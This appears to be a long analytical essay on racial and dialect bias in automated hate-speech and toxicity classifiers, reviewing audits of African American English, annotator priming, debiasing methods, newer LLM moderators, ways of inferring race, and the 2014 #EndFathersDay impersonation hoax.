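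The two words also explain only part of the overall gap. The same classifier flagged 22.2% of all AAE-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones as hate speech or offensive, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. "Bitch" appears in 1.7% of AAE-aligned tweets and 0.5% of white-aligned ones. If the classifier flagged every tweet with either word, and no tweet contained both, these tweets would account for about 3.9 points of the AAE-aligned rate and 0.65 points of the white-aligned rate. That would leave rates of roughly 18.3% and 7.8%, so about three-quarters of the gap must come from something else.

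### Are the two groups' tweets equally abusive?

If a classifier flags one group's tweets more often than another's, the gap is evidence of bias only if it is larger than the real difference in what the groups write. Sap and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in one dialect than in another. They add that checking this would take a deep understanding of social norms about profanity. Davidson and colleagues consider a classifier unbiased if it flags both groups' tweets at equal rates. They expected white-aligned tweets to contain more racism, if anything, because Black people are so often the targets of racism, but they concede that they cannot rule out a real difference between the two collections of tweets.

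Such a difference need not be between Black and white people. If swearing helps a tweet qualify as AAE-aligned, as the abbreviation *af* does, AAE-aligned tweets will contain more swearing than Black users' tweets in general. Davidson and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. It is a serious problem for the audits because the tool that sorts the tweets and the classifier being audited may be responding to the same words.

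However, a real difference in how often the two groups of tweets are abusive would have to be very large to explain the results. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by the 2018 dataset's creators that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the category. The classifier trained on that dataset labeled 17.8% of AAE-aligned tweets and 8.0% of white-aligned tweets abusive. Even if 3% of AAE-aligned tweets and no white-aligned tweets were abusive, the classifier would have wrongly flagged at least 14.8% of the AAE-aligned tweets, compared with 8.0% of the white-aligned ones. It could have wrongly flagged the same share of both groups only if at least 9.8% of AAE-aligned tweets were abusive, which is over three times the top of the estimated range.

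This argument has two weak points. The range is an average for Twitter, and a subgroup's rate could be higher. More importantly, the argument depends on a narrow definition of "abusive". If any rude or profane tweet counts, the true rates could be far higher than 3%, and many of the flags would be correct under that definition. The dispute would then be about whether a platform should act on that definition, and it could not be settled by comparing flagging rates.

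I think the audits show that these classifiers flagged AAE-aligned tweets more often than any plausible difference in harm would justify. They provide weaker evidence about how the classifiers treat Black users. Davidson and colleagues stated their hypothesis in terms of "the racial group the tweet's author is a member of", but had no record of any author's race. Their conclusion that the classifiers would discriminate against African Americans therefore also depends on inferring race from dialect.

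### How much of the gap is swearing?

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to find out which parts of AAE led the classifiers to flag tweets. They trained newer classifiers, based on the language model BERT, on the 2017 and 2018 datasets and ran them on 50,000 tweets with an AAE score of at least 0.9. The classifiers labeled 28.5% of these tweets offensive and 19.9% abusive.

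They then took about 6,000 tweets with swear words and had a program swap each swear word for a milder one with a similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass". The share that the classifiers labeled offensive fell from 96.18% to 64.07%, and the share labeled abusive fell from 67.77% to 51.04%. The share that the 2018 classifier labeled "hate" fell the most proportionally, from 27.89% to 5.50%.

Grammar seemed to have little effect on whether the 2017 classifier called a tweet offensive. Harris and colleagues searched for phrases in four categories, including auxiliary verbs such as *finna* ("about to") and aspectual markers such as habitual *be*. The classifier called 27.9% of the 1,211 tweets with an aspectual marker offensive, compared with 28.5% of the whole collection. But every tweet in the collection had a very high AAE score, so this compares some AAE with other AAE. It doesn't show how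 the classifier would label the same sentence in standard grammar, a comparison the researchers recommend for future work.

Swearing clearly explains many of the flags, but probably not all of them. After the rewording, the classifiers still called 64% of the tweets offensive, more than twice the rate for the full collection. This was partly due to bad rewording, since only 78% of the 50 reworded tweets that the researchers checked by hand had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. But some tweets, such as "Brittany dry butt", remained both offensive and abusive without swear words. The experiment included no white-aligned tweets, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between the dialects comes from swearing. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, controlled for grammar, word categories and meaning, on data that included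 interviews as well as social media, and found that most of the six tools tested were still biased against AAE expressions.

The dialect score used as a proxy for race averages over users whom the classifiers may treat differently. A Black user who writes AAE without swearing may get much less unfair treatment than the audits suggest, while a white user who swears casually may get more.

### Telling annotators that the author is probably Black

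If the labels are the source of the bias, better labelling should reduce it. Sap and colleagues tested this on 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. In each of three conditions, five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated each tweet on whether it was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. In the control condition, 110 workers saw only the tweet. In the dialect condition, 143 workers also saw the dialect that the TwitterAAE model had assigned. In the race condition, 81 workers saw a statement of the author's likely race, such as "likely Black/African American", based entirely on the dialect score.

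The table shows how many of the ratings of AAE tweets were a plain "yes".

| Condition | Offensive to anyone (%) | Offensive to the worker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 42.5 | 26.9 |
| Dialect | 33.1 | 23.2 |
| Race | 30.1 | 18.0 |

Both kinds of priming significantly reduced ratings of offensiveness to anyone. Only race priming significantly changed ratings of offensiveness to the workers themselves.

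Xia and colleagues also conclude from this experiment that if annotators wrongly label harmless AAE as toxic, an audit that relies on their labels will understate the false positive rate. Suppose that 100 AAE tweets are harmless, but annotators label 40 of them abusive. An auditor who trusts the labels counts only 60 harmless tweets. If the classifier flags 15 of those, the auditor reports a false positive rate of 25%. But the classifier learned from similar labels, so it will probably flag most of the other 40 tweets too. If it flags 35 of them, it has flagged 50 of the 100 harmless tweets, and the true rate is 50%.

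The conclusion depends on the primed ratings being more accurate, which the experiment didn't test against any independent standard for which tweets were harmless. The instructions in both priming conditions told workers that words such as the n-word are usually less toxic when a minority speaker uses them, and gave examples that are harmless in AAE. In the race condition, the sample answers marked the tweets by Black authors as not toxic. Some of the drop may therefore have come from workers following instructions. Sap and colleagues note that workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and that about 75% of them were white.

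Priming also involves annotators in inferring an individual's race from dialect. The instructions described dialect as strongly associated with a speaker's race, and workers in the race condition then saw a guess about the user's race, presented as "likely". They could mark the guess as wrong, but usually had only the tweet to judge by. They could therefore give a more lenient reading to a white user who imitates AAE to mock Black people, but not to a Black user who writes a reclaimed slur in otherwise standard English. Repeating the exercise thousands of times may also lead annotators to believe that Black people all write the same way, with swearing and nonstandard spelling.

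Telling annotators that an author is Black seems unlikely to help when the annotators hold racist beliefs, and it could backfire. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

The benefit is worth having, but most of it may be available without guessing the author's race. The average rating of whether a tweet could offend anyone (counting "maybe" as half a "yes") fell from 0.55 to 0.44 whether the instructions named the dialect or the author's race, so naming race added almost nothing. It would be safer to explain what a phrase means in AAE and leave out the author's race. Sap and colleagues didn't test that, because their dialect instructions also mentioned race.

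### From audit to training

An audit uses dialect scores to test an existing classifier. Researchers soon began to use the scores to build new classifiers, so errors in the proxy can affect what the software does to users. Xia and colleagues labeled tweets that scored at least 80% as AAE and all others as non-AAE. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) also took its dialect estimates from the 2016 model.

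The method that Xia and colleagues used is called adversarial training. One component, the encoder, turns a tweet into a list of numbers. A classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the tweet is toxic, and a second program, the adversary, uses them to predict whether it is AAE. After some ordinary training, the process alternates between two steps. The adversary gets better at detecting AAE, and then the encoder and classifier change so as to minimise

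$$\alpha L_{\text{toxicity}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{dialect}}$$

Here $L_{\text{toxicity}}$ is the error in predicting toxicity, and $L_{\text{dialect}}$ measures how far the adversary's output is from 0.5, a pure guess. Xia and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.05, which puts 19 times as much weight on hiding the dialect as on predicting toxicity. If this worked perfectly, the classifier could not penalise AAE because the numbers would contain no information about dialect.

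On the 2018 dataset, the false positive rate for abuse in AAE tweets fell from 20.94% to 17.69%, while overall accuracy fell by less than one point. On 20,000 tweets from the AAE-aligned corpus, the false positive rate fell from 16.44% to 14.29%. Xia and colleagues had no toxicity labels for those tweets and assumed all of them were harmless. They defend this by noting that hate speech is rare and that only about 2% of the tweets contained any of 20 hate terms. The assumption seems reasonable for hate speech but less so for abuse.

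The method failed on the 2017 dataset, where the rate rose from 38.27% to 42.59%. Xia and colleagues attribute this to 97% of the AAE tweets being labeled toxic, which left too few harmless ones to measure any improvement. A deeper problem is that when nearly every AAE tweet in the training data is labeled toxic, removing the traces of dialect also removes much of what the classifier uses to predict the label. On both datasets, accuracy dropped sharply when training continued for too long.

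Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, took the opposite approach and trained a model to recognise AAE, hoping that it would stop misclassifying dialect as offensive. Their dataset of about 45,000 online posts had labels for offensiveness and four related properties, but none for dialect, so they trained a dialect classifier to add them. Of the texts this classifier labelled AAE, 80% were AAE (its precision), and it found 74% of the AAE texts (its recall), compared with 73% and 64% for the original TwitterAAE model.

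Those figures are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. The reference labels came from the TwitterAAE corpus, so the figures measure agreement with the 2016 model rather than with how the people who wrote the tweets speak. The test set was also half AAE, while only about 2% of the full corpus is. The classifier wrongly labelled 19% of non-AAE texts as AAE. In 100,000 texts with 2,000 in AAE, it would correctly label 1,480 as AAE and wrongly label about 18,600 others, so only about 7% of its AAE labels would be right. The share of AAE in the posts the researchers labelled is unknown, but unless it was large, many of the posts labelled AAE were probably something else.

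Adding dialect recognition to a model that detected only offensiveness lowered its false positive rate on AAE from 0.372 to 0.354. But the lowest rate, 0.331, came from a model that learned all five properties together without dialect labels. Adding dialect recognition to that model raised its rate to 0.353. Spliethöver and colleagues still see a benefit from dialect modelling, especially in models that learn a single property, but acknowledge that automatic labels make their results less conclusive.

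### What newer moderation models do

The classifiers audited in 2019 are now out of date. Perspective is deprecated, and platforms are turning to large language models that apply a written policy to each post. These models can use context that the old classifiers ignored, so the 2019 ratios don't apply to them.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight such models, along with Perspective, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, assuming that its author belonged to the community, so the labels didn't depend on guessing anyone's race. Agreement between models and annotators was poor, and worst for the n-word. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, only one model scored above 0 for the n-word, at 0.04. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs, though it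 was designed to screen requests to chatbots rather than free-standing posts.

Chance and Chang also added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions, which helped some models and made others worse. All eight models date from 2024, and stronger ones may do better. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* compared models with 1,854 human participants. It found that larger models' decisions closely matched human judgement, though demographic and lexical biases remained.

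The direction of the error now varies as well. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had a language model rewrite image requests in AAE and four other varieties of English, then ran both versions through safety filters. Because each pair had the same content, they didn't need to assume that two groups of users are equally abusive. One open-source filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard English and 32.4% in AAE. OpenAI's moderation system instead missed more harmful requests in AAE, catching 26.9% of them compared with 30.0% in standard English. The model's AAE may differ from what people write, but a platform cannot assume that its filter has the 2019 bias without testing it.

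Some newer models also do by themselves what Sap and colleagues asked annotators to do. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* found that GPT-4o takes an author's race into account when judging whether a reclaimed slur breaks the rules. The researchers supplied the author's race in that experiment. A platform that wanted the same leniency for real users would need to find out their race, and for most accounts the easiest source is the text itself.

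## How well written dialect predicts self-reported race

Testing how well dialect predicts race requires tweets from people who have stated their race. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018), in *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, built the collection that Sap and colleagues used to group users by self-reported race. Researchers can use it to measure how much a person's writing reveals about their race, and to check whether the gaps in the 2019 audits persist when users are grouped by their own answers.

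### Asking the users

Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar recruited US Twitter users through Qualtrics, a survey company, and paid them $3 per study. Participants chose a race or ethnicity from a list based on the US census and gave a Twitter handle from which they had posted more than 100 tweets. The researchers removed 22 people who admitted they had not been truthful about their handle, along with 10 celebrity accounts. They downloaded up to 3,200 of each user's most recent tweets, about 1,300 on average. Of the 4,132 users, 374 (about 9%) were African American.

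The sample isn't representative. One of the studies accepted only white participants, so the corpus has a higher share of white people than the country does, and it includes only people who were willing to share a handle. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar also left out the 193 people who chose "multiracial" or "other", so they didn't test their models on the people who least fit a single category.

### What an AUC of 0.884 means

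Their best model identified African American users with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.884. This means that it would give a randomly chosen African American user a higher score than a randomly chosen user who isn't African American about 88% of the time. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The table shows the AUC for African American users with different kinds of evidence.

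| What the model uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| Age, gender, education and income | 0.630 |
| Surname patterns | 0.681 |
| Parts of speech | 0.721 |
| Scores learned from the TwitterAAE data, averaged over each user's tweets | 0.802 |
| Clusters of related words | 0.840 |
| Individual words | 0.866 |
| All text features | 0.870 |
| All text features and surname patterns | 0.884 |

The 0.884 therefore includes surnames, and text alone reached 0.870. The model could use any word that Black users wrote more often than others, so even the text-only score is not a measure of dialect. The most predictive words for African American users included *bout*, *naw* and *smh* ("shaking my head"), but also *beyonce* and *trayvon*, presumably after Trayvon Martin, the Black teenager whom a neighbourhood watch volunteer shot dead in Florida in 2012. Someone who tweets about his death in formal English gives the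 model evidence of race without using AAE.

Dialect still seems to matter a lot. With age, gender, education and income controlled for, the word clusters that correlated most strongly with being African American contained slang such as *kno* and *lowkey* (0.28), words for groups of people (0.25) and words for individuals, such as *lil* and *sis* (0.24). A cluster made up mostly of verbs without a final *g*, such as *callin*, also correlated with being African American (0.17).

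The 0.802 in the table is probably the best estimate of how well a dialect score like the 2016 one predicts self-reported race. To get it, Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar trained a model to reproduce the TwitterAAE scores of 50 million tweets, applied it to every tweet in the survey corpus and averaged the results for each user. Their model's scores had a correlation of only 0.53 with the original scores, so the original model might do better.

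AUC also doesn't depend on how many people are in each group. When Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar sorted users into four groups (African American, Latino, Asian and white), labeling everyone white was correct 80.8% of the time. Their model based on individual words was correct 83.7% of the time, or 84.2% with surname patterns added. When they evened out the group sizes, the better model reached 61.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. The text contains information about race, but in a mostly white sample, using it is only slightly more accurate than labeling everyone white.

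### Which Black users the models recognise

The models recognise some groups of Black users better than others. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar trained separate classifiers for different kinds of users, keeping the amount of data and the share of African American users the same within each comparison. The AUC was 0.858 for women and 0.772 for men, 0.878 for users under 26 and 0.759 for older users, and 0.853 for users with incomes under $40,000 and 0.770 for those with higher incomes. The income result fits earlier work that linked AAE to lower incomes, but the same work had led them to expect more AAE from men.

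An audit that identifies Black users by their writing will therefore probably miss more of those who are older, male or better off. If a filter treats these users differently from other Black users, the audit's average will be wrong for Black users as a whole, even if most of the people the audit labels Black are Black.

Text also seems to predict how other people see a user better than how the user identifies. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar used an earlier set of 3,380 users whose race annotators had judged from their profiles and tweets. A model trained on these judgements reached an AUC of 0.946 when predicting further judgements of the same kind, but only 0.859 on the survey corpus. Part of the drop may come from differences in how the two sets of users were chosen. But annotators who read the tweets may also have relied on the same words as the model, including stereotypical ones. If so,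 testing against annotators' guesses would overstate how well a classifier predicts self-reported race.

### One tweet compared with 1,300

Dialect audits usually score single tweets, and a single tweet reveals much less about its author's race. In a footnote, Sap and colleagues report that the AAE score correlated at only 0.21 with being African American in the survey corpus. It correlated at 0.61 with membership in the AAE group in the census-based corpus, but the model that produced the score had also defined that group.

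The 0.21 and the 0.884 are on different scales, so the contrast looks larger than it is. If scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, and 9% of tweets came from Black users, a correlation of 0.21 would correspond to an AUC of about 0.70. The AUC of 0.870 for all text features would correspond to a correlation of about 0.41. These conversions are rough because real dialect scores don't follow bell curves. They suggest that a single tweet's score ranks a Black user above another user about 70% of the time, compared with 87% for a model that can use any word in the user's whole recent history.

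Most of the difference probably comes from averaging. Because people switch between AAE and standard English, a single tweet may reveal little, but over 1,300 tweets even a weak tendency becomes visible. A moderation filter that scores one post at a time doesn't have that history.

### What a positive result says about one author

Suppose that 90 of 1,000 authors are Black, roughly the share in the survey corpus, and that a classifier flags 60% of the Black authors and 10% of the others as Black. It would flag 54 Black authors and 91 others, so only 37% of the 145 flagged authors would be Black.

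These rates are invented but realistic. Under the same bell-curve assumption, they correspond to an AUC of about 0.86, close to what the text models achieved with a user's whole recent history. A classifier that ranks 86% of user pairs correctly can still be wrong about most of the people it labels Black.

A stricter cut-off makes the label more reliable but misses more Black authors. If the same classifier wrongly flagged only 1% of the other authors, it would correctly flag about 21% of the Black ones. It would flag about 28 people, of whom 19 (68%) would be Black, and miss the other 71 Black authors. No cut-off makes the label both reliable and reasonably complete. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar conclude that their models don't perform well enough for use on individuals, and recommend them only for aggregate work, such as adjusting opinion polls based on tweets.

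### What mislabelling does to a group average

Many wrong labels need not ruin a group comparison. Suppose a filter deletes 20% of posts by Black authors and 10% of posts by others, and an auditor uses the hypothetical classifier above to compare the two groups. Let $a$ be the share of authors labelled Black who are Black, and $b$ the share of authors labelled not Black who are not Black. If $B$ and $W$ are the true deletion rates for Black authors and for everyone else, the auditor measures

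$$[aB + (1-a)W] - [(1-b)B + bW] = (a + b - 1)(B - W)$$

Here $a$ is 54/145, or 0.37, and $b$ is 819/855, or 0.96, so the factor is 0.33. The auditor finds deletion rates of about 13.7% and 10.4%, a gap of 3.3 percentage points when the true gap is 10.

*Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*, a paper on misclassified data in health research, calls $a$ and $b$ the positive and negative predictive values. They depend on how many authors are Black. It is easy to use the 60% and 90% that describe the classifier itself by mistake, but they would give a factor of 0.5, which is too high.

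The formula works only if the labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome. Black authors the classifier misses must have their posts deleted as often as those it identifies, and other authors must have theirs deleted equally often whether or not they are mislabelled. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they misjudge who was exposed to a chemical. The *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence* from EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, notes that errors unrelated to the outcome usually make an effect look smaller.

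Because $a$ and $b$ cannot exceed 1, the factor cannot either. Random mislabelling can therefore hide a racial gap but cannot enlarge it, except by chance in small samples. If dialect were only a noisy measure of race, the gap between dialect groups should be smaller than the gap between groups based on self-reported race.

### The dialect gap is larger than the race gap

Sap and colleagues found the opposite. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, that each of their classifiers gave to its main negative label. It groups these averages first by dialect in the census-based corpus, then by self-reported race in the survey corpus.

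| Training data and label | AAE-aligned | White-aligned | Gap | Black users | White users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 dataset, offensive | 38.7 | 18.5 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 13.5 | 6.5 |
| 2018 dataset, abusive | 24.6 | 11.4 | 13.2 | 10.8 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| 2016 dataset, sexism | 17.5 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

The dialect gap is three to six times the race gap. The 2016 row deserves the least weight because two users wrote 70% of the sexist tweets in that dataset, but the other two rows show the same pattern. Random errors in measuring race cannot produce this pattern.

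A simpler explanation is that the classifiers respond to wording, and race matters mostly because Black and white users differ in how often they use that wording. Suppose, as a rough model, that every tweet is either AAE-aligned or white-aligned, and that the classifier treats each kind the same whoever wrote it. The race gap then equals the dialect gap multiplied by the difference in how often Black and white users write AAE-aligned tweets. For the 2017 and 2018 datasets, a difference of about 26 to 32 percentage points would account for the whole race gap. Black users would still be worse off on average, but white users who write AAE would be equally disadvantaged, and Black users who write standard English would not be.

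Errors that depend on the outcome could also produce a dialect gap this large. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bank that approves every loan in a rich neighbourhood and none in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns all applicants to their neighbourhood's majority group gets rates of 100% and 0%, because every error moves an approved applicant into the advantaged group or a rejected one into the disadvantaged group.

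Swearing could have the same effect in a dialect audit by moving white users who swear, along with their flags, into the AAE-aligned group and Black users who don't swear out of it. Whether one calls this a biased measure of race or a measure of dialect, the 20.2-point gap shows how the classifier treats certain wording. Reporting it as the gap between Black and white users would be a mistake.

### Why the two corpora are hard to compare

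Some of the difference between the gaps may come from differences between the two sets of tweets. The census-based corpus contains mostly casual tweets from 2013, while the survey corpus contains recent tweets by paid volunteers. People seem to write differently in the two, since the 2017 classifier gave "offensive" an average probability of 23.3% in the census-based corpus and 14.5% in the survey corpus. Tweets by Black users in the survey corpus averaged 20.0%, only slightly higher than the 18.5% for white-aligned tweets in the census-based corpus.

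The dialect groups are also more extreme than the race groups, which include everything a user wrote. The 80% threshold for the dialect groups removes the tweets in the middle, which probably widens the gap.

Perspective, the toxicity scorer that Sap and colleagues also tested, fits the pattern less well. On 100,000 random tweets from each corpus, its scores correlated at 0.056 with AAE and 0.042 with being African American. Both correlations are very weak, and because they also depend on the size of each group, they don't show which gap was larger.

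A better test would group the same tweets by both dialect and self-reported race. With the survey corpus, a researcher could compare Black and white users' tweets within each dialect category, AAE-aligned and white-aligned. If classifiers respond only to wording, the differences between the two groups of users should be small within each category. Sap and colleagues don't report this comparison.

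Chen and colleagues offer another way to estimate the gap, without sorting people into groups. If a tweet has a 70% probability of having a Black author, it counts as 0.7 of a tweet by a Black author and 0.3 of a tweet by someone else. They prove that this method is accurate in large samples if the outcome is unrelated to race among tweets with the same proxy value. A text-only filter would meet this condition if the probabilities came from the same text. But the method also needs correct probabilities of race, and the TwitterAAE scores are not. Getting correct probabilities would require training a race predictor on self-reports from the platform's own users.

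### Reducing dialect bias may leave the race gap

If dialect were a good substitute for race, making a classifier fairer to AAE should also make it fairer to Black users. Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, using 12,000 random tweets from the survey corpus. They trained classifiers on the 2018 dataset in several ways and compared how often each flagged the tweets as toxic.

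One method, debiased training, pairs the classifier with a second model that receives only the tweet's dialect scores, so that the main classifier learns to rely on other evidence. Another keeps only the third of the training tweets that were hardest for a classifier to learn. As a check, Zhou and colleagues also trained on a random third. The table gives percentages, except for the gap, which is in percentage points. The last column comes from the labelled test tweets in the 2018 dataset.

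| Training method | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged | Gap | False positive rate on AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 12.61 | 7.24 | 5.37 | 16.84 |
| Debiased training | 12.55 | 7.50 | 5.06 | 16.07 |
| Random third | 13.24 | 8.28 | 4.96 | 16.67 |
| Hardest third | 11.67 | 6.36 | 5.31 | 13.71 |
| Relabelled data | 10.60 | 6.93 | 3.67 | 12.69 |

Debiased training narrowed the race gap by 0.3 points, slightly less than randomly discarding two-thirds of the training data did. Training on only the hardest third of the data cut the false positive rate on African American English (AAE) by about 3 points but left the race gap almost unchanged.

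Dialect may still contribute to the race gap. If Black users write AAE-aligned tweets about 30 percentage points more often than white users, as in the rough model above, a 3-point improvement on AAE should narrow the race gap by only about 1 point. The sample probably contains about 1,100 tweets by Black authors, so the standard error of their flagging rate is about 1 point, and the test could easily have missed an improvement of that size. The result does show that a better score on AAE doesn't prove that Black users are better off.

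Relabelling the training data worked best. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a classifier labelled the rewritten version harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless too. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets. When three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes, they agreed with 84% on average. The flagging rate for Black authors fell by 2 percentage points, or roughly 22 tweets out of 1,100. Zhou and colleagues present this as a demonstration and warn against real use, partly because GPT-3's training data probably contained little AAE and the model might add toxic language.

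### Race from profile photos

Another way to avoid the problem is to infer race from something other than the text. Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*, argue that if a researcher infers users' groups from their tweets, any difference in how a classifier treats those groups may come from the words used to infer them. They instead used Face++, a commercial face analysis program, to estimate race from the profile photos of 64,067 users in English hate speech datasets. The resulting labels are a form of perceived race, assigned by software rather than by a person.

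Huang and colleagues then looked for the words that best predicted each group. The n-word and "bitch" were among the top ten for white users, which they present as the opposite of what Davidson and colleagues had found. The evidence for this reversal is weak. They compared white users with everyone else, so their second group mixes Black, Latino and Asian users. They also ranked words by mutual information, which measures how much a word reveals about a user's group but not which group uses it more, and they don't explain how they assigned words to groups. The top words for the non-white group include "feminists" and "freebsd" (an operating system), which probably reflect the arguments in the datasets that the original researchers collected rather than how people of any race usually write.

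Their fairness test is more useful. For the three classifiers that worked well on English, false positive rates for white and non-white users differed by 2.9 to 6.3 percentage points. The paper doesn't report which group had the higher rate. The same classifiers had a larger gap between younger and older users, at 8.3 to 11.8 points.

Using photos avoids the circularity but introduces other errors. Human annotators agreed with Face++ on whether users were white or non-white for 90% of a sample of 50 English-language users, but the sample was small and the distinction is an easy one. Some users post a picture of someone else, and many have no face in their picture. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that Face++ may make more mistakes for some groups than for others.

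### Is self-reported race the right yardstick?

All these tests use self-reported race, or race judged from a face, as the standard a dialect score should match. Field and colleagues object that race has no "ground truth" labels. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, cite research in which people's self-identified race shifted with arrests or changes in class position. The correlation of 0.21 therefore measures how well the dialect score agrees with one measure of race, and a low correlation doesn't show that the score is useless for every purpose.

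Hanna and colleagues argue that the right measure of race depends on the research question. Self-reported race suits research on population change or rates of disease. For studying discrimination, they recommend observed race, and they distinguish between race inferred from appearance and race inferred through interaction, including language and accent. If human moderators treat users worse for sounding Black, self-reported race will understate the problem, since many Black users write posts that don't sound Black to the moderators. A dialect score might then be the better measure, though somebody would still have to check that moderators infer race from the features the score uses.

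Hanna and colleagues also object to a proposal by two other researchers to replace racial categories in machine learning with "race-like" ones that an algorithm derives from patterns of segregation. They argue that people will interpret race-like measures as race anyway, and this objection also applies to dialect scores. Researchers have already drawn conclusions about Black users from the TwitterAAE model's scores. Of the 79 papers on race that Field and colleagues surveyed, nine used the model or its tweets. Field and colleagues found little later use of the survey corpus, although it contains the self-reports that those conclusions require.

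Both groups of critics also worry that repeated use of a few fixed categories makes race look like a natural property of people. Field and colleagues add that studies of race alone can overlook people who face more than one kind of discrimination, such as Black women. But neither group concludes that researchers should stop measuring race. Hanna and colleagues say measuring it remains important for finding out whether a system works worse for some groups, and they recommend using several measures where possible and explaining why they were chosen.

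### If nobody measures the gap

The main reply to these objections is that a company is unlikely to fix a disparity it has never measured. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or related policies, most of them at technology companies. Outside employment, healthcare and parts of finance, few had data on race, so most didn't test their products for racial bias. They often tested for gender and age bias, because they had that data. One interviewee at a social media company said that people asked "Where's race?" every time the team did an assessment.

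This is a good argument for measuring something, but it doesn't make dialect a measure of race. Some interviewees treated proxies as a weak signal. If they found a large disparity, they investigated further, but they didn't draw conclusions about the group the proxy was meant to represent. A dialect gap can likewise be a reason to look at which posts the filter flags and why.

Dialect is a weak signal of race, and it is less useful when a company finds no gap between dialects, because that result doesn't show that the company treats Black users fairly. Random mislabelling could make a real gap look small enough to be chance, and a filter that treats all dialects equally could still penalise Black users for mentioning racism.

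For that, it would have to ask at least some users. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar paid participants $3 per study, so paying everyone in their corpus once would cost about $12,000. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop a large platform. Trust and legal risk are harder to deal with. When one interviewee's team asked social media users whether they would share more demographic data to improve search, most said no because they feared the company would use the data to decide what to show them. Andrus and colleagues also found companies that avoided collecting such data because evidence of discrimination could be used against them in court. Andrus and colleagues don't conclude that companies should simply collect more data, and some of their interviewees rejected the alternative of guessing race without informed consent.

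## Fake Black accounts and the defamation of a group

A Black user who writes standard English or a white user who writes AAE among friends can mislead a dialect classifier without meaning to. Other people imitate AAE on purpose so that readers will think they are Black. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) treat this as an ethical problem for dialect detection in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a survey of research on biased moderation software. They point out that anyone can easily set up spam accounts to "imitate and defame a specific demographic region". They presumably mean a demographic group, and use "defame" in the everyday sense of damaging its reputation.

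They give the example a single sentence. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. People can imitate a written dialect, and nobody has to prove their race to open an account.
2. Someone who wants to discredit Black people can therefore post offensive or absurd things in imitated AAE.
3. A classifier that receives only the text will score those posts as AAE.
4. Anyone who uses the score as a proxy for race will attribute the posts to Black people.

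Steps 1 and 2 are enough to do harm, because people can believe a fake account without any software. The classifier is first used in step 3. There is plenty of evidence for the first two steps but very little for the last two.

### The #EndFathersDay hoax

On 13 June 2014, the Friday before Father's Day, Twitter accounts that seemed to belong to Black feminists began calling for an end to the holiday. *The Black Feminists Behind #YourSlipIsShowing* (Hampton, 2019) quotes one complaining about "white women stealing our good black mens". The Daily Dot reported more than 40,000 mentions of the campaign's hashtags in a day, though some came from real people arguing against the campaign.

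Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, had organised the campaign. BuzzFeed News' *Activists Are Outing Hundreds Of Twitter Users Believed To Be 4chan Trolls* traced it to "Operation: Lollipop", a project run largely by members of men's rights and pick-up artist communities. They posed as women of colour to embarrass activists and turn them against each other. *Raving Amazons* (Crockett, 2014), a first-hand account by one of the women who investigated the hoax, describes a plan, by then running for a year, in which 4chan users were to pose as Black women, trans women and others, study how their communities worked, and then start hashtag campaigns in their name.

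Shafiqah Hudson, a Black feminist who had used Twitter almost since its beginning, noticed one of the tweets while she was looking for a job. She told Todd (2020) in *How Black women tried to save Twitter* that she had never seen the account, although people in her community usually knew each other at least indirectly. The account seemed to have joined two days earlier. The impostors also kept using habitual *be* as if it marked the future, a mistake that AAE speakers noticed at once.

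Hudson started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing, named after a Southern way of telling someone that her underskirt is visible, and other users added accounts they suspected were fake. Within days, activists believed they had found more than 200. One used a photo of Heben Nigatu, a Black writer at BuzzFeed. BuzzFeed News noted that it was unclear how closely the accounts were connected.

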